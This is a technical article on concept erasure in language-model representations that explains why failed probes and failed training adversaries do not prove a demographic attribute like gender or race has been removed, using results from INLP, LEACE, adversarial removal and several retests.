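# Weak Probes and False Claims of Complete Concept Erasure

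## What does a failed probe show about concept erasure?

Concept erasure is the removal of information about a chosen property from the vectors that a neural network computes. A language model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers called its representation, which later software uses instead of the words. This vector usually contains more information than the later task needs. For example, a tool that screens biographies should identify a person's profession, but the vector it uses often encodes the person's gender as well. Researchers who want to prevent this try to change the vectors so that they no longer encode gender, called the attribute or concept, but still encode profession.

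To check whether an attribute has been erased, researchers usually train a probe, a classifier that tries to predict the attribute from the representations. If the probe beats chance level, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, the representations still contain information about the attribute. Accuracy at chance level doesn't show that the attribute is gone, because a probe too weak to find a remaining signal would get the same score.

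Much of this research uses Bias in Bios, a dataset of short web biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) used a copy with 393,423 biographies, each labeled with a gender and one of 28 professions. The researchers ran each biography through BERT, a language model from Google, and kept a single vector from the last layer. The goal is to remove information about gender from that vector while keeping information about profession.

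### Three ways to erase

Linear projection treats the attribute as a set of directions and removes those directions from the vectors. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of *Null It Out*, trains a linear classifier to predict gender, deletes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats this on what remains until no new classifier beats chance. For the BERT biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers, and profession accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

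INLP can delete more directions than it needs to. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces R-LACE, a method that trains a linear predictor against a projection that can delete only a fixed number of directions. Training alternates between updating the predictor to lower its error and updating the projection to raise that error.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) uses a formula instead of such a game. It proves that linear predictors can get no information about a concept from the vectors exactly when every class has the same average vector, and the formula gives the smallest change that makes those averages equal. After this change to the biographies' vectors, logistic regression could predict gender only at chance level, while profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

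Adversarial training changes the network itself. The encoder, which produces the representation, learns together with a second classifier, the training adversary. The adversary learns to predict the attribute from the encoder's output, and the encoder learns to do the main task while making the adversary fail. The adversary's failure is weak evidence that the attribute has been removed. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) reports a run in which the adversary scored 49.0%, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the frozen representations scored 56.0%. Such a classifier is called a post-hoc probe or, in some papers, the attacker.

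Like linear projection, the remaining methods leave the language model unchanged, but they alter its finished vectors nonlinearly. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) extends the R-LACE game to a kernel space, a much larger space of derived features in which a flat boundary corresponds to a curved one in the original space. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, object that this protects the attribute against only one class of adversaries. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small encoders on the finished vectors to reduce a kernel-based measure of statistical dependence between vector and attribute. With suitable kernels, this measure reaches zero only when the two are independent.

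### Guardedness

A probe can detect an attribute only if it can represent a function that predicts it. A linear classifier can only separate vectors with a flat boundary, whereas a network with a hidden layer can bend the boundary. The set of functions a probe can represent is its probe family, and claims about erasure make sense only relative to a probe family. *Null It Out*, by Ravfogel and colleagues, calls a set of vectors guarded for an attribute, with respect to a family, if no classifier in the family predicts the attribute better than guessing the majority class.

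A later definition adds a tolerance. Write A(Z) for the accuracy of the best constant guess at the attribute Z, and A(Z | X) for the highest expected accuracy that any probe in the family reaches when it sees the representation X. Then X is guarded up to ε if

A(Z | X) − A(Z) < ε.

This is the accuracy version from *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022). The paper also gives a version based on log loss, which penalises a probe for assigning low probability to the right answer. That version measures usable information, the information that probes in the family can extract. The two versions can give different results. For example, a probe that always gives the correct gender a probability of 0.501 has perfect accuracy, but its log loss (0.691) is barely below that of a coin toss (0.693).

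Both definitions refer to the best probe in the family. Neither mentions the probe that somebody happened to train.

Even for linear probes, whether a concept appears to be erased depends on the measure. Belrose and colleagues define linear guardedness using convex losses, such as the one logistic regression minimises, and their theorem about equal averages applies only to those losses. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates and form four tight clusters of equal size, one in each quadrant. The vectors for women are in the top right and bottom left, and those for men are in the top left and bottom right. Both groups average to the origin, so the vectors are linearly guarded in the LEACE sense, and LEACE would leave them unchanged. Logistic regression with unlimited data learns zero weights and gives every biography the same prediction. Yet a straight line that separates the top right cluster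 from the other three, with "woman" predicted on its side and "man" on the other, classifies 75% of the vectors correctly. A probe that uses the quadrant classifies all of them correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages also do not rule out a linear score that tends to rank one group above the other.

Guardedness also depends on the population. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a whole set of biographies can be guarded for gender while a probe still recovers gender among the nurses. So in their biography experiments, they trained each INLP classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession.

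### Why success and failure weigh differently

Suppose a post-hoc probe predicts gender with 70% accuracy on biographies it did not see in training, where chance level is 50%. Unless this result is sampling noise, the vectors still contain information about gender, because the probe could not otherwise beat chance. The test has to use held-out data because a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. Even a badly tuned probe proves leakage if it reaches 70% on held-out data.

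A failed probe does not prove that a concept has been erased. Its measured accuracy is only a lower bound on what the best probe could achieve, and a lower bound of 50% is uninformative because guessing reaches it too. To get an upper bound, one has to know how far this probe might fall short of the best one.

*Null It Out* also applies INLP to word vectors to try to remove the difference between the most male-associated and the most female-associated words. A linear support vector machine separated the two groups with 100% accuracy before erasure and 49.3% after it. A small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after erasure, but a support vector machine with a radial-basis kernel, which is also a nonlinear probe, performed at chance level.

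An evaluator who used the kernel machine as the only nonlinear check could have reported that gender was safe from nonlinear probes, even though it could still be recovered with 85% accuracy. The paper reports the kernel machine's result in a footnote and does not explain it. Radial-basis kernels can approximate a very wide range of boundaries, so the probe probably did not fail because its family was too narrow for the signal. The settings or data are more likely causes, but the paper does not test them.

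A positive control, which tests the same probe on data known to contain the attribute, would have exposed the weak probe. The signal in the control data has to resemble the one that might remain after erasure. The 100% score before erasure is a limited control because it shows only that a linear probe can find a strong linear signal. It doesn't show that the probe can find a faint or nonlinear signal, which is the kind erasure is likely to leave.

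### Where the missing accuracy goes

Learning theory has a standard way to account for the shortfall between the best accuracy that any function could reach and the accuracy on the evaluator's screen:

best possible − measured = (best possible − best in the family) + (best in the family − best fit to the sample) + (best fit to the sample − measured).

The first bracket is the approximation error, which arises when the probe family is too narrow to contain the function needed to predict the concept. The second is the estimation error, which arises when there are few training examples and the function that fits them best is not the one that predicts new cases best. The last is the optimisation error, which arises when training does not find the best-fitting function.

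To see how the terms add up, suppose the biographies are spread throughout the four quadrants instead of sitting in tight clusters, with equal numbers of men and women, and quadrant matches gender for 80% of them. Nothing else in the vector indicates gender, so no probe can exceed 80% accuracy. An evaluator uses 300 biographies to train a network with three hidden units and a heavy penalty on large weights, stops after two passes through them, and measures 55% accuracy.

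| Function | Accuracy | Points lost | Term | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best function of any kind | 80% | | | |
| Best network that the size and penalty allow | 74% | 6 | Approximation error | Three hidden units, heavy weight penalty |
| Such a network fitted as well as possible to 300 biographies | 62% | 12 | Estimation error | Small training set |
| Network after two passes | 55% | 7 | Optimisation error | Short training |

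A probe is underpowered if its settings and data would make it miss a signal of the size in question. For example, an evaluator's probe might detect only five points of leakage above chance when the erasure has left 30.

Some causes affect more than one error term. Regularisation, usually a weight penalty, in effect narrows the probe family, so a heavy penalty raises the approximation error. It often also lowers the estimation error, which is why people use it. Poor tuning can raise any of the terms. Too small a learning rate leaves training unfinished, too strong a penalty rules out the function one needs, and too weak a penalty on 300 examples lets the network fit noise. Early stopping is hard to assign to a single term. It keeps the probe from reaching the best fit to the sample, which counts as optimisation error. But on a small sample the best fit may itself be poor, in which case stopping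 early improves held-out accuracy and the optimisation error becomes negative.

For the same reason, fixing one cause may not be enough. Training this evaluator to the end would bring its score to 62%. Replacing its three hidden units with a hundred while still using 300 biographies could make the score worse.

A larger test set does not show what the probe misses either. With 400 test biographies, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 2.5 points, and many readers would accept 55% as roughly chance. The test split in *Null It Out* has 98,344 biographies, which lowers the standard error to about 0.16 points. The evaluator could then be quite sure that this probe scores 55%, but would know no more than before about the 25 points it misses.

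### Limited and complete claims

These results do not mean that linear erasure failed. Ravfogel and colleagues say in *Null It Out* that INLP does not protect the attribute against nonlinear classifiers, and they describe their own neural probe's 85.0% result as expected. The method is meant for vectors that go straight into a linear decoder. Belrose and colleagues likewise limit their proof to linear predictors. If a neural network trained on LEACE output recovers gender, the vectors still carry information about gender, but the theorem is not refuted. Anyone can check the LEACE claim without a probe by comparing the average vectors of the classes, ideally on biographies that were not used to fit LEACE.

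Earlier work had assumed that if no linear probe can find gender, a linear classifier for another task cannot reveal gender through its predictions. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on the BERT biographies after R-LACE, when linear probes got no more than 2% above the majority baseline. They trained one linear model to sort the biographies into four to eight labels and a second to predict gender from the label alone. Together, the two models recovered gender almost completely. As with the quadrants, this works because choosing the highest-scoring of several labels is a nonlinear step. Linear guardedness can therefore hold while a linear classifier's predictions still reveal gender. The first model was trained specifically to pass gender on, so the result does not show that ordinary profession classifiers leak as much. For tasks with two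 classes, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the leak stays small under certain assumptions.

A claim of complete erasure means that the representation and the attribute are statistically independent, so no probe in any family can beat chance. One probe of any kind that succeeds on held-out data refutes the claim, but no number of failed probes proves it, because the attribute may be present but hard to extract. In a footnote, Belrose and colleagues give an extreme case in which a representation holds the attribute in encrypted form, so that it is fully present but no feasible computation can read it.

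The same ambiguity affects methods that come with a theory of complete erasure. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) write that earlier nonlinear methods leave it uncertain "whether the attribute is removed or merely harder to recover". Their own method trains an encoder whose output should be independent of gender, and a decoder that rebuilds the original vector from that output plus the gender label. They prove that perfect reconstruction and exact independence together suffice for what they call perfect nonlinear guardedness. On the BERT biographies, gender accuracy was around 56%, which they treat as approximately chance, and profession accuracy was about 74%. They note that the proof describes representations that meet the ideal conditions, and that training on a finite sample may not produce one. For the encoder they trained, the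 evidence of erasure is dependence tests on held-out data and failed nonlinear probes.

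## Why can the attribute be recovered after the training adversary has failed?

Post-hoc probes recovered the attribute after adversarial training in all four settings that Elazar and Goldberg tried. The training adversary predicts the attribute at every step, so researchers can use it as a probe and may wrongly conclude that the encoder has removed the attribute when the adversary's accuracy falls to chance level.

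### How adversarial removal works

Call the encoder h, so that a text x has the representation h(x). A task classifier c predicts the task label y from h(x), and the training adversary, adv, predicts the attribute z from the same vector. Write L for the log loss. The adversary's weights change so as to minimise

L(adv(h(x)), z),

while the weights of the encoder and the task classifier change so as to minimise

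L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(adv(h(x)), z).

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's objective improves when the adversary's predictions get worse. The number λ sets how much the adversary's errors count relative to the main task. At λ = 0 the adversary has no influence on the encoder.

Most implementations use a gradient reversal layer, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015. The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes with respect to the weights, and training lowers the loss by moving each weight a small step against its slope. The reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. One training step works like this:

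1. The encoder turns a batch of texts into vectors, which pass through the reversal layer unchanged.
2. The task classifier predicts y, the adversary predicts z, and the software computes both losses.
3. The slopes of the adversary's loss pass back through the adversary, and its weights move so that it predicts z better.
4. The reversal layer multiplies these slopes by −λ before they reach the encoder, so the encoder's weights move in a direction that makes the same adversary predict z worse. The slopes of the task loss reach the encoder unreversed.

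No real function behaves like this layer, because a function that returns its input has slope 1, not −λ. Training with it therefore does not descend any single loss. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) warn in *Domain Adversarial Training* that such training can cycle instead of converging.

### The experiment with tweets

Elazar and Goldberg took their race labels from a collection of 59.2 million tweets, for which Blodgett and colleagues had estimated each author's race from location and wording. They kept tweets whose label had a confidence above 80%, and used African-American English and Standard American English as stand-ins for Black and white authors. Because the labels come partly from the wording, Elazar and Goldberg describe this as an extreme case in which language is very predictive of the attribute. The labels for gender and age (18 to 34, or 35 and over) came from a separate dataset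 of 436 Twitter users, for which annotators had consulted LinkedIn profiles.

Neither of the two main tasks is obviously connected to these attributes. In the sentiment task, the network predicts whether a tweet originally contained positive or negative emojis. In the mention task, it predicts whether the tweet named another user. The researchers had deleted the emojis and names from the tweets. Each dataset had at least 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets, and the researchers used the development tweets for testing. They balanced every split for both the task label and the attribute, so guessing scores 50%.

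The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and updates a vector after each word. The final vector, with 300 numbers, was the representation. The task classifier and the adversary each had one hidden layer of 300 units. Elazar and Goldberg gave the post-hoc probe the same architecture as the adversary and the same training and development tweets.

| Task and attribute | Probe, no adversary in training | Adversary at the end of training | Probe after adversarial training | Share of above-chance accuracy left |
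|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 51.0% | 56.0% | 41% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 53.9% | 63.1% | 61% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 50.5% | 58.5% | 84% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 50.4% | 57.3% | 78% |

With 10,000 test tweets, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is half a percentage point, so sampling noise in the test set does not explain the probe's success. The adversarial training removed some information, most in the sentiment setting. For gender, it removed only 1.6 of the 10.1 points by which a probe originally beat chance, while the adversary's score suggested that almost nothing was left.

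I inferred the adversary's accuracies in the table by subtracting the paper's reported gap between probe and adversary from the probe's score. This gives 51.0% for sentiment and race, but Elazar and Goldberg report 49.0% in their text. Both figures are one point from 50%, so the researchers probably measured each classifier's distance from 50% before subtracting. They note elsewhere that a score below 50% is as informative as one above it, since reversing every prediction turns 49% into 51%. If they calculated the gaps this way, the adversary for mention and race may have scored 46.1% instead of 53.9%.

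The adversary and the probe came from the same probe family and trained on the same tweets, so neither a narrow family nor a small sample can explain why the adversary failed and the probe succeeded. The difference must come from the third source of missing accuracy, optimisation. The probe trained on fixed vectors, whereas the adversary's inputs changed after every step.

The test also made the attribute harder for the probe to recover, because the encoder had been trained throughout to hide it in these same training tweets. When Elazar and Goldberg switched to 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training, recovery of race in the sentiment setting rose from 56.0% to 59.7%.

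### Overfitting and rare words

The encoder and adversary might have overfitted, removing the attribute completely from the encodings of the training tweets but not from those of new ones. To check this, Elazar and Goldberg trained probes on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. If the attribute had been completely removed, the probes would have scored near 50%. They scored between 58.1% (mention and gender) and 64.3% (mention and race), so the attribute was still present in the encodings of tweets that the encoder had trained on.

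The researchers also repeated the sentiment and race experiment with ten random seeds and trained one probe for each encoder. At least nine of the ten probes gave the correct label for 776 development tweets. Independent guessing would produce about 107 such tweets among 10,000. Different training runs therefore tend to leave the attribute recoverable in the same tweets.

Rare words may be part of the reason. Words in the consistently classified tweets occurred less often in the training data than words in tweets on which the ten probes split evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that the vectors for rare words get too few updates during training to lose their association with one group. But rare words are unlikely to account for most of the leak. A probe scored 67.8% when the researchers combined the word vectors of a well-guarded encoder with the LSTM layer of a leaky one, and 59.3% when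 they combined leaky word vectors with a well-guarded LSTM layer.

Barrett and colleagues (2019) later questioned whether probes of this kind find leftover information at all or learn accidental regularities in the data.

### Stronger adversaries

If the adversary failed because it was too small, the probe should have recovered less of the attribute after training with a larger one. Elazar and Goldberg tried adversaries with 500 to 8,000 hidden units, values of λ from 0.5 to 5, and ensembles of up to ten adversaries with different starting weights. The probe had 300 hidden units throughout.

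They also built an unbalanced version of the sentiment and race data, in which the task and the attribute are correlated. For example, 80% of the positive tweets might come from one group and 80% of the negative tweets from the other. They still trained and tested the probe on balanced data, because otherwise it could have predicted race from sentiment alone. The table shows how many percentage points the probe's accuracy was from 50%, with the lowest and highest result for each kind of change.

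| Adversary | Sentiment, race | Mention, gender | Mention, age | Sentiment, race (unbalanced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 | 23.5 |
| Standard (300 units, λ = 1) | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 10.6 |
| 500 to 8,000 units | 6.2 to 8.1 | 5.4 to 8.9 | 4.3 to 10.2 | 13.8 to 19.4 |
| Other values of λ | 6.8 to 10.2 | 4.9 to 7.8 | 3.2 to 8.5 | 12.0 to 18.2 |
| Two, three or five adversaries | 4.8 to 7.4 | 4.1 to 6.4 | 5.7 to 8.8 | 8.6 to 20.8 |

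None of these changes removed the attribute completely, and none worked best in every case. On the unbalanced data, every larger adversary left more leakage than the standard one. For age, the adversary with 5,000 hidden units left 10.2 points of leakage, slightly more than training with no adversary. Five adversaries together did better than one in all four columns, but they made training less stable. With ten adversaries, or with λ = 5 in the sentiment setting, the network did not learn the main task.

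Each result is a single number with no measure of spread across random seeds, so small differences may be due to chance. The overall pattern still makes sense, because a larger hidden layer lets the adversary represent more functions, but the standard adversary's failure to find the attribute was not due to a lack of such capacity.

### Why the adversary fails while the attribute remains

The adversary's accuracy depends on both the representation and the adversary's current weights. Each update to the encoder treats those weights as fixed, so the encoder can reduce the adversary's accuracy by changing how it encodes the attribute, without removing it.

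A one-dimensional example shows this exactly. Suppose the attribute z is +1 for half of the texts and −1 for the other half, and there is no main task. The representation is a single number, s·z, where s is the encoder's only weight. The adversary multiplies this number by its own weight w and predicts +1 if the result is positive. For every text, it gives the correct label the probability 1/(1 + e^(−ws)), so its loss is

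L = log(1 + e^(−ws)).

The adversary classifies every text correctly if s and w have the same sign, and every text incorrectly if they have opposite signs. In both cases the representation contains the attribute in full, because s·z differs between z = +1 and z = −1. The attribute is absent only when s is zero.

Write p = 1/(1 + e^(ws)) for the probability that the adversary gives to the wrong label. With λ = 1 and very small training steps, gradient reversal changes the two weights at these rates:

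dw/dt = p·s

ds/dt = −p·w

The squared distance of the point (s, w) from the origin then changes at the rate

2s·(−p·w) + 2w·(p·s) = 0.

The distance stays constant, so the two weights move around a circle. If they start at s = 0.1 and w = 0, p is always close to one half. At a learning rate of 0.01, a full turn takes about 1,257 steps.

| Part of the turn | s | w | Adversary's accuracy | New probe's accuracy |
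|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.1 to 0 | 0 to 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Second quarter | 0 to −0.1 | 0.1 to 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Third quarter | −0.1 to 0 | 0 to −0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Last quarter | 0 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0 | 0% | 100% |

In the first quarter the adversary classifies correctly, so gradient reversal pushes s down. Then s passes zero and keeps falling, because the adversary's weight w is still positive and the adversary now misclassifies. Meanwhile w falls until its sign matches that of s, and the process repeats with the signs reversed. A new probe trained at almost any moment only has to learn the current sign of s to classify every text correctly.

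The adversary's accuracy averages 50.1% over a full turn, which looks like successful erasure. The average is higher on a larger circle, because both weights change more slowly while the adversary's predictions are correct, so they stay correct for a larger share of the time. The average accuracy is about 58% at a distance of 1 from the origin and about 80% at a distance of 2.

The same equations appear in research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce data that a discriminator cannot tell from real data. In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018), Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin study a GAN with one weight for each player. All the real data lie at zero, and the generator places all its output at a single point. The paper proves that with infinitely small steps, the two weights stay at a constant distance from the equilibrium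 and never reach it. If both players take ordinary steps at the same time, the distance grows at every step, whatever the learning rate. In the example above, it would grow by about 1.6% per turn. Mescheder and colleagues observed stable cycles when the players took turns. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) writes out the differential equations for this game, and *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) extends the proof to another GAN objective.

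Real adversarial removal is less regular than this. In the sentiment and race run, the adversary's accuracy fluctuated around 50% rather than swinging between 0% and 100%. This may be because a representation with 300 numbers encodes the attribute in many directions at once, and these directions circle out of step, so the adversary's successes and failures cancel out. Elazar and Goldberg did not test this explanation.

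One of their negative results is evidence that circling is not the whole explanation. They reset the adversary's weights every few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and it did not help. In the example it would help, because setting w to zero leaves the point at distance |s| from the origin, usually closer than before, so repeated resets would shrink the circle. They also trained the adversary for a few epochs before it influenced the encoder. This did not help either, but that result is consistent with the example, because a head start makes w larger and so widens the circle.

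The encoder may also change faster than the adversary can relearn the attribute, even without a full cycle. A probe trained on frozen vectors would then beat the adversary for the same reason as in the example.

### Damping the game and changing its objective

Several researchers have tried to make training converge. Mescheder and colleagues prove that their GAN converges near the equilibrium if the discriminator's loss includes a penalty on its slope. In the one-dimensional example, this is a penalty on w², which pulls w towards zero at every step, so that s and w spiral inwards and the attribute disappears. A weight penalty can therefore improve the training adversary, although the same penalty may make a post-hoc probe miss a signal. The proof concerns GANs, so it does not show that penalties remove attributes from real text representations.

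Acuna and colleagues keep the objective but replace ordinary gradient steps with Runge–Kutta methods, which follow the underlying differential equations more accurately. They worked on domain adaptation, where the attribute to hide is which of two datasets an example came from. Accuracy on the new dataset improved by up to 3.5%, with fewer than half the training iterations. This shows that the classifier transferred better, but not how much of the attribute a new probe could recover. Their method would not solve the one-dimensional example either, because following the equations more accurately would keep the weights closer to the circle. Their convergence guarantee does not apply here. It assumes an equilibrium that satisfies a strict stability condition, which the point s = w = 0 does not satisfy.

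A different repair changes what the encoder gains from the adversary's mistakes. Under the usual objective, the encoder does best when the adversary is confidently wrong, but an adversary can only be confidently wrong if the representation contains the attribute. Roy and Boddeti, in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019), therefore train the encoder to make the adversary uncertain. The adversary minimises its prediction error as before. The encoder and the task classifier minimise

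task loss + α · KL(q ‖ U),

where q is the adversary's predicted distribution over the attribute's classes, U gives every class the same probability, and KL measures how far q is from U. The weight α plays the role of λ. Minimising this term maximises the entropy, or uncertainty, of the adversary's predictions.

For small weights in the one-dimensional example, the new term is about (ws)²/8. With α = 1, the weights follow ds/dt = −w²s/4 and dw/dt = s/2, so s moves towards zero but never past it. Starting from s = 0.1 and w = 0, s approaches zero while w settles near 0.84, and the representation loses the attribute. Roy and Boddeti plot a similar comparison for a game with one weight for each of the three networks. With the task predictor's weight at zero, training circled under the usual objective and converged under theirs. All inputs in that game are identical, so it shows the training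 dynamics but has no attribute to remove.

Their tests on data correctly used newly trained adversaries. In a dataset of face photographs, the attribute was which of five directions the light came from. A new adversary identified it with 57% accuracy after ordinary adversarial training and 40.2% after entropy training, while accuracy at recognising the person was 89% in both cases. This is a clear improvement, but random guessing would score 20%. For points drawn from four simulated clusters, a new logistic regression predicted the attribute with 63% accuracy, down from 70%.

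Another of their results probably shows no improvement. On the Adult dataset, which records people's income and personal details, a new adversary's accuracy for gender fell from 67.7% to 65.5%. Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019), in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, put the accuracy of guessing on this dataset at 67.4%, so ordinary adversarial training had already brought the adversary to chance level and left very little room for improvement. The results on German, a dataset of 1,000 bank customers, are hard to use because the two papers disagree. For entropy training, Roy and Boddeti report an adversary accuracy of 72.7% and name gender as the attribute, while Sadeghi and colleagues list 80.0% and name age.

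### Solving for the best adversary

The most direct repair is to find the best adversary for the current representation at every step, and to take into account how that best adversary would change if the representation did. Suppose the adversary in the one-dimensional example predicts z by ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty on the weight:

(1 − ws)² + γw².

The best weight is w = s/(s² + γ), and the remaining loss is γ/(s² + γ). This loss rises steadily as s approaches zero from either side, so an encoder that increases the loss moves s straight towards zero without circling. Flipping the sign of s doesn't change the loss, because the best w flips with it.

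The penalty is necessary here because without it, the best adversary would have zero loss for every s except zero, and the encoder would have no gradient to follow. But the penalty also makes the adversary miss information that other probes can recover, so an exact solution is exact only for the adversary that the researchers specified. With γ = 0.0001 and s = 0.001, the loss is already 99% of its maximum, although an unpenalised probe could still read the attribute perfectly from the sign of the representation.

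Sadeghi and colleagues found a formula that solves the whole game, including the encoder, when all three networks are linear and use squared error. The encoder keeps directions in which the data's relation to the task outweighs its relation to the attribute. A variant first maps the data into a kernel space but keeps the adversary linear. On the Adult data, a newly trained network with two hidden layers predicted gender with 67.4% accuracy, the same as guessing. On German, it predicted age with 80.9% accuracy, compared with about 81% for guessing. The formula guarantees the best trade-off only for linear adversaries, so the evidence against nonlinear leakage is that this network did no better than guessing.

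Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti (2021), in *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers*, kept a neural network as the encoder but used kernel ridge regression, which can represent curved boundaries, as the adversary. For each batch of data, their method, OptNet-ARL, calculates the best adversary with a formula and trains the encoder by passing gradients back through that formula. They argue that an imperfectly trained adversary, like any weak probe, can only overstate how much the encoder has removed.

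They then froze each encoder, trained new classifiers on its output, and repeated everything with five random seeds. On German, a new adversary predicted age with a median accuracy of 87.1% after ordinary adversarial training, compared with 87.0% on the raw data, so ordinary training had removed nothing measurable. After OptNet-ARL, accuracy was 80.1%, close to the guessing rate of about 81%. This is the clearest success of an exact adversary among these experiments, but the new adversary was only a logistic regression and the dataset is small. According to the paper's text, the ordinary method also encoded each person as 50 numbers and OptNet-ARL as only one, which may explain part of the difference, although the paper's list of architectures gives one for both.

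The accuracy of ordinary training also varied widely on these data, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points across the five seeds. The 2019 study lists 80.2% for the same method and dataset. A single run can therefore look like complete erasure or no erasure at all.

Elsewhere the exact adversary made less difference. On Adult, all the adversarial methods brought gender prediction to roughly chance level. In photographs of celebrities, Sadeghi and colleagues found that every method could hide gender when the task was to detect a smile. The correlation between those two attributes was only 0.02. When the task was to detect high cheekbones and the attribute to hide was smiling, the correlation was 0.45, and OptNet-ARL reached better combinations of task accuracy and leakage, with less variation between runs. With attributes this closely related, no encoder can hide one completely and keep full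 accuracy on the other.

A formula for the best adversary is convenient but not essential. Ferber, Gupta and colleagues, in *Differentiable Optimal Adversaries for Learning Fair Representations*, use logistic regression, which has no such formula, and train it to convergence for each representation. At the best weights W*, the slope of the adversary's penalised loss is zero. If the representation changes slightly, W* must change to keep the slope at zero. Differentiating this condition shows how W* responds to each vector, so the encoder's update can include that response.

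They compared a fully trained adversary with ordinary adversarial training on four datasets. For each method, they measured the highest main-task accuracy reached while a new logistic regression's accuracy at predicting the attribute stayed below a cutoff. On the German dataset, with a cutoff of 90%, fully training the adversary raised task accuracy from 69.7% to 72.0% under the usual objective and from 70.7% to 73.3% under the entropy objective. It also gave higher task accuracy in most of the other comparisons.

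These results concern the trade-off between task accuracy and leakage, and many of the cutoffs allow a lot of leakage. For COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, even the strictest cutoff allowed the new classifier to predict race with up to 98% accuracy. For Adult, the strictest cutoff was 68%, which is close to chance, but a network trained with no attempt to hide gender also met it. Ferber and colleagues measured leakage only with logistic regression, the same type of model as their training adversary, so their tests could not detect an attribute that remained in a nonlinear form.

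## Which other studies found an attribute that had been reported removed?

Between 2018 and 2021, other groups, like Elazar and Goldberg, recovered an attribute after a first test had found little or nothing. They worked with reviews, census records, photographs, word vectors and recorded speech. Their encoders were small by current standards, so the exact accuracies are mostly of historical interest. But an evaluator can make the same mistakes with an encoder of any size, and a biology paper from 2026 reports a similar failure.

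The original reports of removal were wrong for different reasons. Some relied on a classifier that was still being trained against the encoder, and others on a probe too simple to detect the attribute. In one case, nobody had tried to recover the attribute.

### A new copy of the training adversary

The closest match to the tweet experiment comes from research on rewriting text, for example turning a negative review into a positive one. Many of these systems used an adversary to remove sentiment from the representation, so that the decoder, which writes the new review, would take the sentiment from a separate input. In *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018) tested whether the adversary had removed the sentiment. They trained such a system with different weights on the adversary's loss, then trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as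 the adversary, on the finished representations.

| Weight on the adversary's loss | Adversary during training | New classifier afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.001 | 85.0% | 92.6% |
| 0.01 | 75.5% | 91.3% |
| 0.03 | 61.2% | 93.5% |
| 0.1 | 57.6% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 52.8% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 85.2% |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 lowered the adversary's accuracy by 32 points but did not lower the new classifier's. Even at a weight of 10, the new classifier kept about 80% of the above-chance accuracy it had without adversarial training, if positive and negative reviews are equally common and guessing therefore scores 50%.

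The two columns are not quite comparable, because the adversary's accuracy was measured on training reviews and the new classifier's on test reviews. Classifiers usually do better on their training data, so this probably understates the gap. As in the tweet experiment, the two classifiers had the same architecture, so the adversary failed because the encoder kept changing, not because its probe family was too narrow.

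The leak did little harm when the task was rewriting reviews. Subramanian and colleagues got better rewrites when they dropped the adversary from their own system, though a system that relies on an adversary for privacy would have to keep it.

In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity, while an adversary pushed the encoder to hide other attributes of the samples. They give tissue, sex and sequencing platform as examples of such attributes. They report that a logistic regression trained afterwards on the fixed representations could still recover attributes. Logistic regression is one of the simplest probes, so this retest did not depend on a more powerful classifier.

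### Logistic regression as the only check

Training a new probe on frozen vectors does not reveal a remaining attribute if the probe is too simple. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, trained encoders against a three-layer adversary but tested the representations with logistic regression. On three datasets of personal records, including Adult, its accuracy stayed close to the majority rate, and they concluded that nobody could recognise the attribute from the representations. They drew the same conclusion about the variational fair autoencoder (VFAE), an earlier method that penalises differences between the groups' distributions of vectors.

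Xie and colleagues gave their encoder the attribute as an extra input so that it could correct for the attribute, for example by brightening a photograph labeled as dark. The encoder could therefore easily have passed the attribute on, and only the pressure from the adversary kept it out of the representation.

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, rebuilt the adversarial method and the VFAE and trained new probes on their output. The probes used the architecture of the three-layer adversary, with depth varied from logistic regression to three hidden layers. On Adult, where guessing scores 67.5%, they report 88.8% accuracy for the adversarial method and 88.2% for the VFAE. They also reproduced the low accuracy in the original VFAE paper, which had used logistic regression. The VFAE comparison is therefore close to a controlled experiment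 in which only the probe family grows.

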